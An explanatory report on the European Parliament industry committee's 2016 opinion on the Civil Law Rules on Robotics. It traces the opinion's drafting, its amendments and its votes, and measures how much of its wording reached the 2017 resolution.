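# The European Parliament industry committee's opinion on the 2017 Civil Law Rules on Robotics

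## The robotics report and the role of the industry committee

On 13 October 2016 the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) adopted an opinion on how European law and policy should treat robots and artificial intelligence. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's text and steers it to a vote, was the Estonian liberal Kaja Kallas. The opinion advised the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI), where the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux was writing a report on civil law rules for robots. Her main question was who should pay when a robot injures somebody or breaks something. The full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017.

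How much ITRE could contribute to that resolution depended partly on what procedure allowed a committee in its position to insist on and what a resolution of this kind could achieve.

### A request for a law

The Commission, the European Union's executive, normally proposes laws, which Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend and pass. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament, by a majority of its members, to ask the Commission to submit a proposal. If the Commission declines, it only has to give Parliament its reasons.

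Under Rule 46 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, in the January 2017 edition (European Parliament, 2017), the resolution needs a majority of all sitting members, not just of those who vote. In a chamber of 751 seats, that meant 376 votes. The resolution must name a legal basis and include recommendations on what the law should contain, and Parliament may set a deadline. Under a separate agreement between the institutions, the Commission should reply within three months and say what it intends to do.

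JURI's final text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed this pattern. It requested a directive, a type of EU law that member states must turn into national law, with Article 114 as its legal basis, which lets the Union harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. It set no deadline. Delvaux's explanatory statement left it to the Commission to present any legislation "eventually" and described Parliament's role as paving the way. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for JURI, contains the same reservation about the Commission's right of initiative.

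The resolution was not legally binding, so robot makers, courts and national governments could ignore it. For any of its recommendations to become law, the Commission would have had to propose a directive, Parliament and the Council to pass it, and the member states to write it into national law. ITRE's opinion was further still from becoming law, since it only advised another committee on how to word Parliament's request to the Commission.

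### What Delvaux proposed

On 20 January 2015, JURI set up a working group on the legal questions that robotics and AI raise. The group included members from ITRE, the internal market and consumer committee (IMCO) and the employment committee, so ITRE members were involved well before Delvaux had a draft. On 21 April 2016, JURI held a hearing with outside experts, which EU Reporter's *Rise of the robots* covered. One of the experts, Andrea Bertolini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna and the University of Pisa, called for a European robotics agency to develop technical standards. Delvaux spoke of "urgent questions", citing drones and self-driving cars as examples.

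Her first text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. Its recitals, the lettered clauses that give reasons, open with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. One recital raises the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if humanity is unprepared, threaten its capacity to "ensure the survival of the species".

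The report's legal core is narrower and starts from a gap Delvaux saw in existing law. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, an injured person can claim from a producer without proving carelessness, but must prove the damage, a defect in the product, and the causal link between them. A care robot might leave the factory in working order, learn from its surroundings for two years, and then cause harm that nobody foresaw. There may be no manufacturing defect to prove. Delvaux concluded that the directive would not cover the damage such machines could cause.

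She proposed strict liability, which requires proof of damage and its cause, but not of fault. The 1985 directive already requires no proof of fault, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective. Under her proposal, they would only have had to link the damage to the robot's harmful behaviour. Once the responsible people were identified, they would share liability according to how much instruction they had given the robot and how autonomously it acted. Under the draft, the longer a robot's "education" had lasted, the more its "teacher" would owe.

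Under compulsory insurance, the producers or owners of robots would have had to buy cover for damage their machines might cause, much as motorists must. A compensation fund would have paid where no insurance existed. Delvaux recommended insurance more firmly in the annex to her draft, where she wrote that the EU should establish it, than in the body, where she called it a "possible solution" for the Commission to study.

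The most unusual idea was the electronic person, a proposed legal status under which an advanced robot would itself be liable for damage it causes. A robot has no money, but related options in the draft suggest how it could pay. A fund attached to a robot, or to a category of robots, could take in contributions from the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner and the user, and even payments for the robot's services. In return, the contributors would have limited liability. Victims could claim for damaged property only up to the limits of the fund, although claims for other kinds of damage would not be capped. This might worry potential victims and appeal to potential defendants. Delvaux asked the Commission only to explore the implications of the status, as one of six options, when it assessed the impact of a future law. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that in the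 plenary debate of February 2017 she insisted that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of assimilating them to humans.

Delvaux also proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots, based on criteria set by the Commission. Each robot would have had an individual number that let anyone dealing with it look up the fund behind it. An EU agency for robotics and artificial intelligence would have run the register and given public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. Delvaux wanted the agency to have "a proper budget", which seems inconsistent with her statement near the end of the draft that the whole proposal would have no financial implications.

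A "Charter on Robotics" in an annex contained a voluntary ethics code for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under the licences, for example, designers should build in kill switches and users may not turn a robot into a weapon.

Finally, Delvaux argued that if robots took over much human work, social security systems funded by contributions from wages could run short of money. She therefore wanted member states to seriously consider a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She also wanted companies to disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social contributions by using them instead of staff.

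### What a committee opinion could do

Parliament gives each file to one responsible committee, which for the robotics report was JURI. Other committees may deliver an opinion, and six did. For a resolution of this kind, an opinion is a list of suggestions for parts of the text.

| Committee | Rapporteur and group | Status | Vote | Date on the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market and consumers (IMCO) | Dita Charanzová, ALDE | Ordinary | 11 October 2016 | 12 October |
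| Environment and public health | Cristian-Silviu Buşoi, EPP | Ordinary | 13 October 2016 | 14 October |
| Industry, research and energy (ITRE) | Kaja Kallas, ALDE | Ordinary | 13 October 2016 | 15 November |
| Employment and social affairs | Ádám Kósa, EPP | Ordinary | 8 November 2016 | 9 November |
| Transport and tourism | Georg Mayer, ENF | Associated | 10 November 2016 | 16 November |
| Civil liberties (LIBE) | Michał Boni, EPP | Associated | 17 November 2016 | 23 November |

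Rule 53 governed ordinary opinions. JURI had to vote on the suggestions and annex every opinion to its report, but it did not have to accept any suggestions. The committee giving the opinion had to keep to subjects within its own remit. Its chair and rapporteur could attend JURI's meetings on the matter as advisers. If JURI rejected the committee's suggestions, the committee could not table them again as amendments before the full Parliament.

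The transport and civil liberties committees had a stronger position as "associated committees" under Rule 54. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups, grants this status when a subject falls almost equally within the remit of two or more committees, or when different parts of it belong to different committees. An associated committee agrees the timetable jointly with the responsible committee, and the two rapporteurs must try to agree on their texts. If an amendment concerns a matter within the associated committee's exclusive competence, the responsible committee must accept it without a vote. If competence is shared, the responsible committee may reject the amendment, but the associated committee can then take it directly to plenary.

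ITRE had none of this. If the civil liberties committee lost a vote in JURI on a question the two committees shared, it could put its proposal to the whole Parliament, but ITRE, as a committee, could not take a rejected suggestion any further. The transport and civil liberties committees seem to have joined late, since Delvaux's draft of May 2016 named only the other four as opinion-giving committees.

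These rules come from the January 2017 edition. AALEP's *General Revision of the Rules of Procedure in the EP* reports that most of that revision took effect on 16 January 2017, after both ITRE and JURI had voted. The test for associated status was older, however, and appears in nearly the same words in Rule 50 of an earlier edition (European Parliament, 2013).

Individual members could also propose amendments in JURI, and political groups could table them in plenary. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 55 amendments under her name, including one in JURI to delete the recital about Frankenstein's monster. If a phrase that ITRE favoured appears in the resolution, it most likely came from the opinion, but it could have come by another route.

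### Kallas and the other negotiators

ITRE deals with industrial policy, research programmes, energy, space, and the networks and technologies of the information society, several of which involve robotics. The EU's main robotics programme, a public-private partnership called SPARC, drew on Horizon 2020, the Union's research budget, which ITRE oversaw in Parliament. EU Reporter said the programme had 120 projects and €700 million available until 2020. JURI was responsible for compensation for accidents, the central subject of Delvaux's draft, while ITRE approached the file from the perspective of industry and research. Agence Europe's *MEPs stress symbiosis between robots and humans* (2016) reported complaints from ITRE members that Delvaux had concentrated too much on robots and too little on cooperation between robots and people.

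The European Parliament's *Opinion with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) names Kallas as rapporteur. She belonged to the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe group. She later served as prime minister of Estonia (2021–2024) and became the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs in December 2024.

A rapporteur does not negotiate alone. Other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the text and bargain over it on their group's behalf. For the ITRE opinion Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, lists six:

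- Michał Boni, for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP)
- Martina Werner, for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Delvaux's own group
- Ashley Fox, for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR)
- Michel Reimon, for the Greens/European Free Alliance
- Neoklis Sylikiotis, for the left-wing GUE/NGL
- Barbara Kappel, for the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom (ENF)

Two of the eight groups in that Parliament, ALDE and the Eurosceptic EFDD, have no one on the list. ALDE already had Kallas as rapporteur. Boni was also the rapporteur for the civil liberties opinion, which came with stronger rights.

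### The timeline, and a puzzle about dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2015 | JURI sets up its working group on robotics and AI |
| 21 April 2016 | JURI hears outside experts |
| 31 May 2016 | Date of Delvaux's draft report |
| 8 September 2016 | Date of the ITRE members' amendments to Kallas's draft opinion |
| 13 October 2016 | ITRE adopts the opinion |
| 12 January 2017 | JURI adopts its report |
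| 15 February 2017 | Parliament debates the report in plenary |
| 16 February 2017 | Parliament adopts the resolution |

Copies of the opinion carry two further dates. The Latvian copy, the European Parliament's *Atzinums ar ieteikumiem Komisijai par Civiltiesību noteikumiem par robotiku* (2016), is dated 17 October 2016. The English text is dated 15 November, as is the Finnish copy, the European Parliament's *Lausunto suosituksista komissiolle robotiikkaa koskevista yksityisoikeudellisista säännöistä* (2016). Yet the Latvian and Finnish copies have the same version number, PE583.918v03-00, and both give 13 October as the date of the vote.

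The most likely explanation is that Parliament's staff issued the opinion in October and reissued it a month later with small corrections, although neither copy has a note about this. The other five committees issued their opinions one to six days after voting, a pattern that fits 17 October but not 15 November, which was 33 days after the vote. The wording also differs slightly. The Latvian copy lacks the adjectives in the November text's call for an "ambitious and cross-sectorial" innovation policy and its mention of "reformed" intellectual property law.

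The second clue is weaker than it seems, because a translator may have dropped the words. Translators made mistakes elsewhere. In the Finnish copy, growth in robotics will create a significant number of jobs, but in the English version it will automate them. ITRE's decision is best dated to 13 October, and the safest source for its wording is the English version of 15 November, which JURI annexed to its report.

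## What the opinion asked for and who wrote it

The opinion has two recitals and eleven paragraphs. ITRE offered eight paragraphs for the body of JURI's resolution and three for its annex. Kallas's draft was shorter, and committee members proposed 75 amendments to it in September 2016.

### Kallas's draft and the members' additions

A member who wants to change a paragraph usually copies it out with the change included, so the amendments reveal most of Kallas's draft. For example, Parltrack's *Activities of Barbara KAPPEL related to 2015/2103(INL)* includes her amendment 31, which repeats a paragraph on connectivity and ends with a request to expand broadband in "structurally weak regions". Other amendments to the same paragraph lack that request, so it must be Kappel's and the rest Kallas's.

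The draft had two recitals and eight paragraphs. ITRE kept all eight paragraphs in some form, lengthened most of them, and added three more.

| Paragraph of the opinion | Place in the draft | Additions and their likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pro-innovation policy | Paragraph 1 | AI alongside robotics, faster industrialisation (Reimon); industries other than manufacturing (amendment 51) |
| 2. Industrial strategy | None | Whole paragraph (Werner) |
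| 3. Connectivity | Paragraph 2 | Net neutrality (Reimon) |
| 4. Interoperability and security | Paragraph 3 | Cybersecurity group (Werner); secure communication (probably Boni) |
| 5. Data | Paragraph 4 | The Commission's data initiative, respect for data protection (Werner) |
| 6. SPARC and research | Paragraph 5 | Forecast studies (Beghin and Tamburrano); start-ups, open innovation (amendments 57 and 58) |
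| 7. Work and skills | None | Complementing people (Werner); social and environmental measures (Reimon); digital skills (amendment 34) |
| 8. Medical robots | None | Whole paragraph (amendment 54) |
| 9. Legal certainty | Paragraph 6 | Consultation and continuous dialogue (Werner) |
| 10. Code of conduct | Paragraph 7 | Research community (Werner); end-users (amendment 68) |
| 11. Licences | Paragraph 8 | Warning on new intellectual property rights (Reimon) |

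Parltrack's full list of amendments doesn't name the members who proposed them, but its pages for individual members show which amendments were theirs. *Activities of Martina WERNER related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists eight amendments in ITRE, and *Activities of Michel REIMON related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists eleven. A phrase that appears in both an amendment and the opinion is good evidence of where the passage came from, but not proof, since several members may have wanted the same thing.

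It is not known who tabled amendments 51 and 54. Neither appears on the pages for Werner, Reimon, Kappel or Kallas, or among the amendments that two Italian members, Tiziana Beghin and Dario Tamburrano, tabled together. That leaves the other shadow rapporteurs (Boni, Fox and Sylikiotis) and the committee's ordinary members as possibilities.

Parltrack's *Activities of Dario TAMBURRANO related to 2015/2103(INL)* names Tamburrano as a shadow rapporteur on the opinion, but Parltrack's list of six omits him. He belonged to the EFDD, so that group may have had a negotiator after all.

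### The claim that teams are 85% more productive

Recital A, from Kallas's draft, states that robot-human teams "could be 85 % more productive" than robots or humans alone. A footnote credits the figure to research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) "following joint experience" with BMW and Mercedes-Benz. The figure almost certainly comes from a laboratory experiment that measured something other than productivity.

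In *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011) tested a program that lets a robot choose and time its own actions while it works with a person. Sixteen people each built three structures from building blocks with the help of a mobile robot. The person did all the building, but either partner could fetch the bags around the room that held some of the blocks. For eight participants, Chaski chose the robot's next action and tried to keep the person from waiting. The other eight had to direct the robot aloud, one step at a time. People working with Chaski spent 85% less time idle than those who directed the robot.

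Cutting idle time by a given percentage doesn't necessarily raise output by the same percentage. Suppose a job takes ten minutes and the worker spends one of them waiting. Cutting the wait by 85% saves 51 seconds, which raises output per hour by about 9%. For the same cut to raise output by 85%, the worker would have had to spend more than half of the original time waiting.

The experiment also could not show that a team beats a person or a robot working alone, because every participant worked with a robot. Under the rules, a person could fetch only one bag between structures, so the robot had to fetch at least three. The robot was slower, taking 65 to 120 seconds to fetch a bag that a person could fetch in 15 to 30.

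Journalists seem to have reported a reduction in idle time as a gain in productivity. MIT Technology Review's *How Human-Robot Teamwork Will Upend Manufacturing* (2014) reported that Shah's laboratory was developing robots with BMW. It said that efficient teams can be more productive than people or robots alone and, separately, that teamwork in Shah's experiments had cut idle time by 85%. Hollinger's *Meet the Cobots* (Financial Times, 2016) combined the two claims, stating that researchers working with BMW had found teams "about 85 percent more productive than either alone".

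Just before that sentence, Hollinger described how Mercedes-Benz had replaced robots with people on some lines to gain flexibility. She did not report that Mercedes-Benz had taken part in the MIT research, but Kallas names both carmakers in her footnote, so this article, published four months before the amendments, is her most likely source. Fortune (2021) later quoted a speaker who applied the claim to teams in BMW's assembly plant.

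None of ITRE's requests depends on the exact number, but that number was the only evidence the committee offered that people and robots achieve more together.

### Europe's share of industrial robotics

According to recital B, the Union has "more than 25 %" of the supply and use of industrial robots. For this figure, ITRE cited only the Commission's web page on robotics under Horizon 2020, and did not say what year it was for or how it was calculated. The Commission funded the field, so it had an interest in presenting Europe as a leader.

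The recital also combines Europe's supply of robots with its use of them, and the two can differ widely. A robot built in Germany and installed in China adds only to the supply. Hollinger put worldwide sales of industrial robots in 2015 at a record 240,000, so a quarter of use would have meant about 60,000 new robots a year in the EU.

Amendment 4, whose author is also unknown, added that the market would grow by 8 to 9% a year. The European Parliament's committee report, drafted by Delvaux, states that robot sales rose by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014. The two figures may be compatible, since ITRE's is an estimate of growth and Delvaux's describes past sales. But the difference is large. A market growing at 8.5% a year doubles in about eight and a half years, compared with less than four and a half at 17%.

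ITRE concluded from the EU's share and the expected growth that robotics was "an industrial strategy priority". Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Tiziana BEGHIN related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that the phrase came from Beghin and Tamburrano. They had wanted the priority to be keeping Europe's leading position, whereas ITRE applied the phrase to the sector itself.

### Industrial policy and the Kuka takeover

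Kallas wanted the Commission to promote a "pro-innovation policy" that would help companies build robots into their value chains, the steps that turn materials into finished products. She also asked the Commission to assess whether Europe needed to modernise its laws or develop common guidelines. She argued that companies need a joint approach to grow across the Union.

Reimon extended the paragraph to AI and asked for a shorter path from innovation to large-scale production. He had wanted small firms to drive this, especially in 3D printing, but ITRE dropped that part. ITRE also softened the prediction in Amendment 51 that robotics would matter far more to the competitiveness of other industries, such as farming, transport and healthcare, than to manufacturing, writing instead that it "could" have more impact.

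In amendment 26, Werner stated that countries outside the EU were challenging Europe's lead in robotics, for instance by taking over European manufacturers. She asked the Commission for an industrial strategy showing how the EU could keep jobs, growth, know-how and much of the value chain. ITRE adopted the amendment almost word for word.

She probably had in mind Kuka, a German company that was one of the world's leading makers of industrial robots. In June 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea offered €115 a share for Kuka, which valued the company at €4.6 billion. Space Daily's *China's Midea begins takeover bid for German robotics firm* (2016) reported concern in Europe that advanced technology would pass to China. Midea had secured almost 86% of the shares by 20 July, according to *China's Midea snares near-86% stake in Germany's Kuka* (2016). Space War's *China's Midea grabs near-95%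 stake in German firm Kuka* (2016) reported a 94.55% stake on 8 August. The deal still needed regulators' approval.

The ITRE amendments are dated exactly one month later. Werner was a German member, and the bid was the obvious recent example of what she described. However, neither her amendment nor the opinion mentions Kuka or China, so the link is an inference.

In Fortune's *Kuka Would Welcome Chinese Ownership, Robotics Chief Says* (2016), Stefan Lampa, the head of Kuka's robotics business, argued that Chinese ownership should benefit the company, which already sold 25 to 30% of its robots in China. ITRE did not ask for a power to block purchases like the one proposed for Kuka, and it left the content of the strategy to the Commission.

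### Networks, data and research money

Robots that exchange data with other machines need reliable connections. Kallas therefore asked the Commission for a framework to meet Europe's future connectivity needs. Reimon added that access to broadband and 5G networks should respect net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic equally. Under that principle, an operator could not favour a large robot maker's data over a start-up's. ITRE did not discuss whether some uses, such as remote surgery, might need priority.

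Kallas also wanted systems, devices and cloud services to work together, with security and privacy built in from the design stage. A factory whose robots communicate only with their maker's software may find it too expensive to switch suppliers. To avoid such lock-in, she recommended open standards, open platforms and new kinds of licence. All of this was in her draft. In JURI, she also called for open-source software and hardware, according to Parltrack's page on her amendments.

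ITRE added a passage on the security of data that people and robots exchange. Amendments 40 and 42 had contained nearly the same words, as had Boni's draft opinion for the civil liberties committee, so he is the likely source. The request for a planned high-level group on cybersecurity to discuss robots and AI came from Werner.

The paragraph on data starts from the fact that machine-learning algorithms need data to learn. Kallas asked for an "ambitious strategy" on the free flow of data. Werner tied this to an existing Commission initiative and insisted on respect for data protection and intellectual property law. In the final text, the committee also asked the Commission to clarify who owns data and who may use it. This matters when, for example, a robot's maker and the factory that operates it both want the data the robot collects.

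On research, Kallas asked the Commission to increase support for SPARC in the mid-term review of the EU's multiannual budget. ITRE did not name a sum. It added forecast studies to estimate future connectivity needs. Beghin and Tamburrano had wanted such studies for a narrower purpose. ITRE also put more emphasis on cooperation between global companies, small firms and start-ups.

### Work, skills and medicine

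Kallas's draft had no paragraph on jobs. ITRE added one, which opens with Werner's idea that robots should complement human capabilities rather than replace them. In the next sentence, ITRE predicts that robotics and AI will "automate a significant number of jobs" while reducing people's exposure to dangerous conditions. The two ideas could be compatible if machines took over hazardous tasks and the workers moved to other jobs, but ITRE did not explain how that would happen.

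ITRE asked instead for a long-term assessment and for measures to address social, environmental, ethical, liability and educational questions. Part of this wording comes from Reimon's amendment 55. ITRE also wanted schools to teach digital skills, including coding, from the early years, and training to continue throughout working life. The opinion left out more specific proposals on work, such as amendment 23, which would have let workers share in productivity gains through shorter hours without a loss of pay.

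The paragraph on medical robots follows amendment 54 closely. It mentions precise surgery, repetitive procedures, rehabilitation and the movement of supplies within hospitals. Unlike most of the other paragraphs, it contains no request to the Commission.

### Three recommendations for the annex

ITRE's first recommendation for the annex was that any future legislation should provide "legal certainty without stifling innovation", which was Kallas's phrase. Companies can plan more easily if they know which rules will apply, but rules written too early may suit machines that soon become obsolete. Werner added calls for consultation and continuous dialogue with those affected. She had named industry, trade unions and researchers as examples, but ITRE settled on "a diverse range of relevant stakeholders".

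Kallas wanted the Commission to develop an ethical code of conduct with robotics engineers, and ITRE added end-users, researchers and other stakeholders to those it should work with. Delvaux's draft report already contained a finished code, so ITRE was in effect asking for the people who would follow the code to help write it.

Delvaux's model licences set out duties, while ITRE treated licences more as commercial agreements and asked for respect for contractual freedom and room for new licensing arrangements. Reimon added a warning against new intellectual property rights that could hamper innovation and the exchange of expertise. The warning was aimed at Delvaux's request that the Commission develop criteria for when works produced by computers or robots could qualify for copyright. Copyright in such works might reward the machines' owners, but it could also prevent others from building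 on the works.

### What ITRE left out

The opinion takes no position on strict liability, electronic persons, the register of robots or the European agency. It also omits compulsory insurance, the compensation fund and basic income. It mentions liability only once, in the list of matters that need long-term assessment.

Members had proposed that any legislation distinguish between a natural person and a legal entity (amendment 65) and that there be consistent rules on criminal liability and war crimes (amendment 70). ITRE adopted neither amendment, most likely because civil liability was JURI's responsibility. Kallas addressed liability and legal status in JURI through amendments in her own name, so ITRE's silence on them is weak evidence of her views.

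ITRE's opinion has a similar gap on technical standards. It supported open standards, which different companies can use to make their products work together, and mentioned standardisation bodies as research partners. But it had no paragraph on harmonisation, which replaces differing national technical requirements, on safety for instance, with common ones. IMCO devoted three paragraphs to standardisation. As Parltrack records, Kallas had proposed in IMCO that harmonised standards for robotics should be an EU priority, and IMCO adopted much of her wording.

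### The vote

ITRE adopted the opinion by 54 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The record lists who attended but not how each person voted, so the one opponent is unknown. Werner, Boni, Fox, Kappel, Sylikiotis and Tamburrano attended, but Reimon is not listed.

Kallas had negotiated the text with the other groups, which may help explain the 93% majority. The Socialists gained an industrial strategy and the Greens net neutrality, while Kallas kept every request in her draft. The adopted text left out the contested proposals on working time and legal personality. The margin was not unusual for this file, as the environment committee adopted its opinion by 61 votes to none and IMCO by 35 to 1 with 1 abstention. Members may also have found the opinion easy to support because JURI was free to reject its suggestions.

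## How much of the opinion's wording is in the resolution

About a quarter of ITRE's opinion (213 of roughly 875 words in the English texts) is in the resolution word for word, or very nearly. This wording is spread over five of the resolution's 68 numbered paragraphs, which concern network connections, open technical systems, research funding, the purpose of robots, and robots in hospitals. ITRE's two broadest requests, for a pro-innovation policy and an industrial strategy, are missing.

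### Recognising ITRE's words

Shared wording doesn't prove that the resolution took a passage from ITRE's opinion. It is fair to credit ITRE only if the passage is missing from Delvaux's draft report and no other opinion or amendment is a more likely source.

The resolution contains an ethics code for engineers, as ITRE had asked, but the European Parliament's draft report already included one. The opinion's influence on the resolution therefore has to be judged against the draft report.

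Ruling out other sources is harder. Parltrack counts 926 amendments to the file across Parliament's committees, and members sometimes tabled the same text in more than one committee. For example, ITRE's paragraph on work and the resolution's recital E both contain the phrase "transform lives and work practices", but an amendment tabled in JURI explains the recital better than ITRE's opinion does. Recital E goes on to mention efficiency, safety and better services, which the opinion does not mention in that context. The fuller wording is in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a list of the first 132 amendments in JURI, where Michał Boni and four other centre-right members proposed it as amendment 32.

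Boni and the same colleagues also proposed what became recital L, on new liability concerns in the workplace. Both recitals closely resemble amendments 49 and 73, which ITRE had received in September and mostly left out. Another amendment that ITRE left out, on how far people can predict and direct a robot's behaviour, is almost identical to paragraph 50 of the resolution. Boni may have written the ITRE versions too. Parltrack's *Activities of Michał BONI related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 35 amendments under his name, including amendment 4, the source of the market-growth estimate in ITRE's recital B. He cited a European research agenda for robotics for that estimate.

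Small differences in wording can help show how a passage reached the resolution. If ITRE altered a member's amendment and the resolution has the altered version, the text probably came from the opinion and not directly from the member. But even an exact match shows only that words passed from one document to another, not how much they mattered to the members who voted for the resolution or to the Commission that received it.

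### Paragraph by paragraph

| ITRE's opinion | Result | Nearest text in the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Recital A. Productivity of robot-human teams | Absent | Paragraph 33 mentions human error, in the environment committee's words |
| Recital B. Europe's market share | Absent | Recital D has Delvaux's sales figures instead |
| 1. Pro-innovation policy | Absent | None |
| 2. Industrial strategy | Absent | None |
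| 3. Connectivity | Copied | Paragraph 8 |
| 4. Interoperability and security | Partly copied | First half in paragraph 9; the rest resembles part of 21 |
| 5. Data | Similar, origin uncertain | Paragraph 21, mostly in LIBE's words |
| 6. SPARC and research | Partly copied | SPARC clause in paragraph 7 |
| 7. Work and skills | Partly copied | Opening in paragraph 3 |
| 8. Medical robots | Copied | First half of paragraph 34 |
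| 9. Legal certainty | Similar, origin uncertain | Recitals B and X, paragraph 49 |
| 10. Code of conduct | Absent | The annex keeps Delvaux's finished code |
| 11. Licences and intellectual property | Similar, origin uncertain | Paragraph 18 |

### The five copied passages

The paragraph on connectivity is the clearest case of the resolution using the opinion's wording. Delvaux's draft had nothing on broadband or 5G. ITRE's paragraph appears unchanged in the European Parliament's committee report, and the final resolution only shortens "artificial intelligence" to "AI". Reimon wrote "in the spirit of the net neutrality principle" in his amendment, according to Parltrack, but ITRE's opinion and the resolution both have "fully in line with". The opinion is therefore a much more likely source of the resolution's wording than his amendment.

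JURI took the first 66 words of ITRE's paragraph on interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, and dropped the other 84, which concerned security. Delvaux's annex already stated that connected robots should be able to work together. ITRE added the warning about lock-in and the call for open standards, open platforms and new licensing models.

Only 22 of the 88 words in ITRE's research paragraph are in the resolution, but they include its request for funding. Delvaux had asked for stronger funding of robotics research in general. Paragraph 7 of the resolution names SPARC and calls for more support in the mid-term review of the EU's long-term budget, in ITRE's exact wording except for an abbreviation that JURI spelled out. The rest of paragraph 7 comes from Delvaux's draft, which had the passage on a smoother path from research to market, and from the employment committee,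 which had called for a structured public dialogue.

ITRE's forecast studies and its goal of open innovation are missing from the resolution. Paragraph 6 mentions public-private partnerships, which ITRE had praised and Delvaux's draft had not mentioned, but the phrase is too common to count as evidence of ITRE's influence.

The resolution's third paragraph opens with ITRE's sentence that robot technology should complement human capabilities and not replace them. The wording again suggests that the sentence came from the opinion. ITRE and the resolution both refer to "the development of robot technology", while Werner's amendment, as Parltrack records it, was about what "robotics" should focus on. Laura Ferrara and nine other members proposed a similar principle in JURI, but they wrote of supporting and boosting "the abilities of man".

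The legal affairs committee left out the industry committee's prediction that robots will automate many jobs and its request that schools teach coding. Paragraph 45 of the resolution does call for digital skills in education, but it closely follows the employment committee's opinion.

The first half of paragraph 34 is ITRE's paragraph on medical robots, with "medicine robots" changed to "medical robots". The second half, about cutting healthcare costs, comes from the environment committee. The attribution to ITRE is the least certain of the five, because ITRE took the passage almost unchanged from amendment 54, and the member who tabled that amendment could have proposed the same text in JURI, as Boni did with other passages.

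### What the resolution left out

The resolution has no equivalent of ITRE's industrial strategy. Parliament wanted the Union to remain a leader in robotics research (paragraph 6), but a country can lead in research while foreign companies buy its manufacturers. The resolution does not mention such takeovers, which had worried ITRE.

The resolution didn't take much, if any, of ITRE's wording on a pro-innovation policy either. It has a recital on the benefits of a coherent European approach for industry, but Delvaux had written most of it before ITRE voted. Her draft had also asked the Commission to check whether existing EU laws needed adapting to robots and AI, which was close to ITRE's request that the Commission assess the need to modernise legislation. The final text contains neither request.

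Part of the explanation may be that industrial policy had little to do with a report on civil law. That can't be the whole explanation, because JURI accepted funding for SPARC, which had just as little to do with civil law. It may have helped that the SPARC clause was short and fitted easily into a paragraph Delvaux had already written.

The resolution also omits both of ITRE's recitals, including the dubious claim that robot-human teams could be 85% more productive.

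### The recommendations for the annex

Parliament asked the Commission to follow the resolution's annex when drafting the directive. None of ITRE's three recommendations for the annex appears in it. All five copied passages are in the body of the resolution.

Recital B comes closest to ITRE's call for legal certainty "without stifling innovation". It uses the same phrase in urging lawmakers to consider the legal and ethical implications of robots. The recital seems to combine several proposals made in JURI. Jean-Marie Cavada had suggested the reference to legal and ethical implications, Daniel Buda had added "effects", and Angel Dzhambazki had wanted lawmakers to act "without putting a full stop to innovation". "Without stifling innovation" may have come from ITRE, or someone in JURI may have improved Dzhambazki's wording. Delvaux's draft already included "legal certainty".

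ITRE also wanted the Commission to consult a diverse range of people before proposing a law. The annex instead calls for consulting a much narrower group: a European research project on robotics and neuroscience, including scientists and experts who can assess the risks.

Parliament kept Delvaux's ethics code with small changes, so ITRE did not get the joint drafting process it had requested. Parliament also kept the model licences, without the reference to contractual freedom that ITRE had requested.

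Copyright is harder to judge. Delvaux's draft included two requests for criteria for copyright in machine-made works, one in the body and one in the annex. The European Parliament's resolution contains neither. This is consistent with ITRE's warning against new intellectual property rights, but the resolution does not include the warning itself.

Other members had opposed copyright for machines. In ITRE, Reimon proposed that robots could not be authors and that the information they produced should not qualify for copyright. IMCO received an almost identical amendment, but neither committee included the proposal in its opinion. In JURI, Buda wanted to keep the criteria and add them to a recital. ITRE's warning may have helped those who wanted to remove the criteria, but no wording proves it.

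JURI appears to have adapted the replacement text in paragraph 18 from LIBE's wording on a different problem. The text calls for a "horizontal and technologically neutral approach" to intellectual property across the sectors that could use robots. LIBE had used nearly the same terms about regulating robotics in general, with an emphasis on data protection. The explanatory statement in JURI's report still describes a demand for copyright criteria, so either the deletion came late or nobody updated the statement.

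### Data, standards and artificial limbs

Paragraph 21, on data, makes many of the same points as ITRE's fourth and fifth paragraphs. It supports the free movement of data and calls for secure communication between people and robots. But more of the text comes from LIBE's opinion. The resolution repeats LIBE's description of the free flow of data as "paramount to the digital economy", and it takes from LIBE the passages on protecting networks of robots and on designers' duty to make products "safe, secure and fit for purpose".

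The paragraph's final request shows that the clause on secure communication came from LIBE, though the clause alone could have come from either committee. In that request, Parliament asks the Commission and the member states to "support and incentivise" the necessary security technology. Two amendments in ITRE had contained those words, and LIBE kept them, but ITRE replaced them with a request to build security into public policy. Boni, who worked on both opinions, may have carried the text between the committees.

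The final resolution omits ITRE's requests for a data strategy and for clarity about who owns data. Delvaux's draft had raised data ownership in a recital and in the section on ethics, but JURI removed it from both, and the resolution does not mention it anywhere else.

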